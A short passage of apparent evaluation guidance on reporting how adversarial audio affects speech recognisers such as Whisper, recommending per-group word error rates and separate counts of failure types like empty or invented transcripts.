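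A recogniser can do worse on some groups of speakers than its overall interval suggests. Shah and colleagues found that attacks on audiobooks raised Whisper large-v2's WER much more for women than for men. The sheet should give clean and attacked WER for such groups where there are enough speakers.

The report should list each type of failure separately, because an empty transcript and a believable invented sentence can have the same WER. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), adversarial recordings produced the highest rates of invented text for every model tested, higher than natural changes such as a different kind of speech. The tester should also count each type of failure on the clean recordings, so that readers can see which failures the attack caused.
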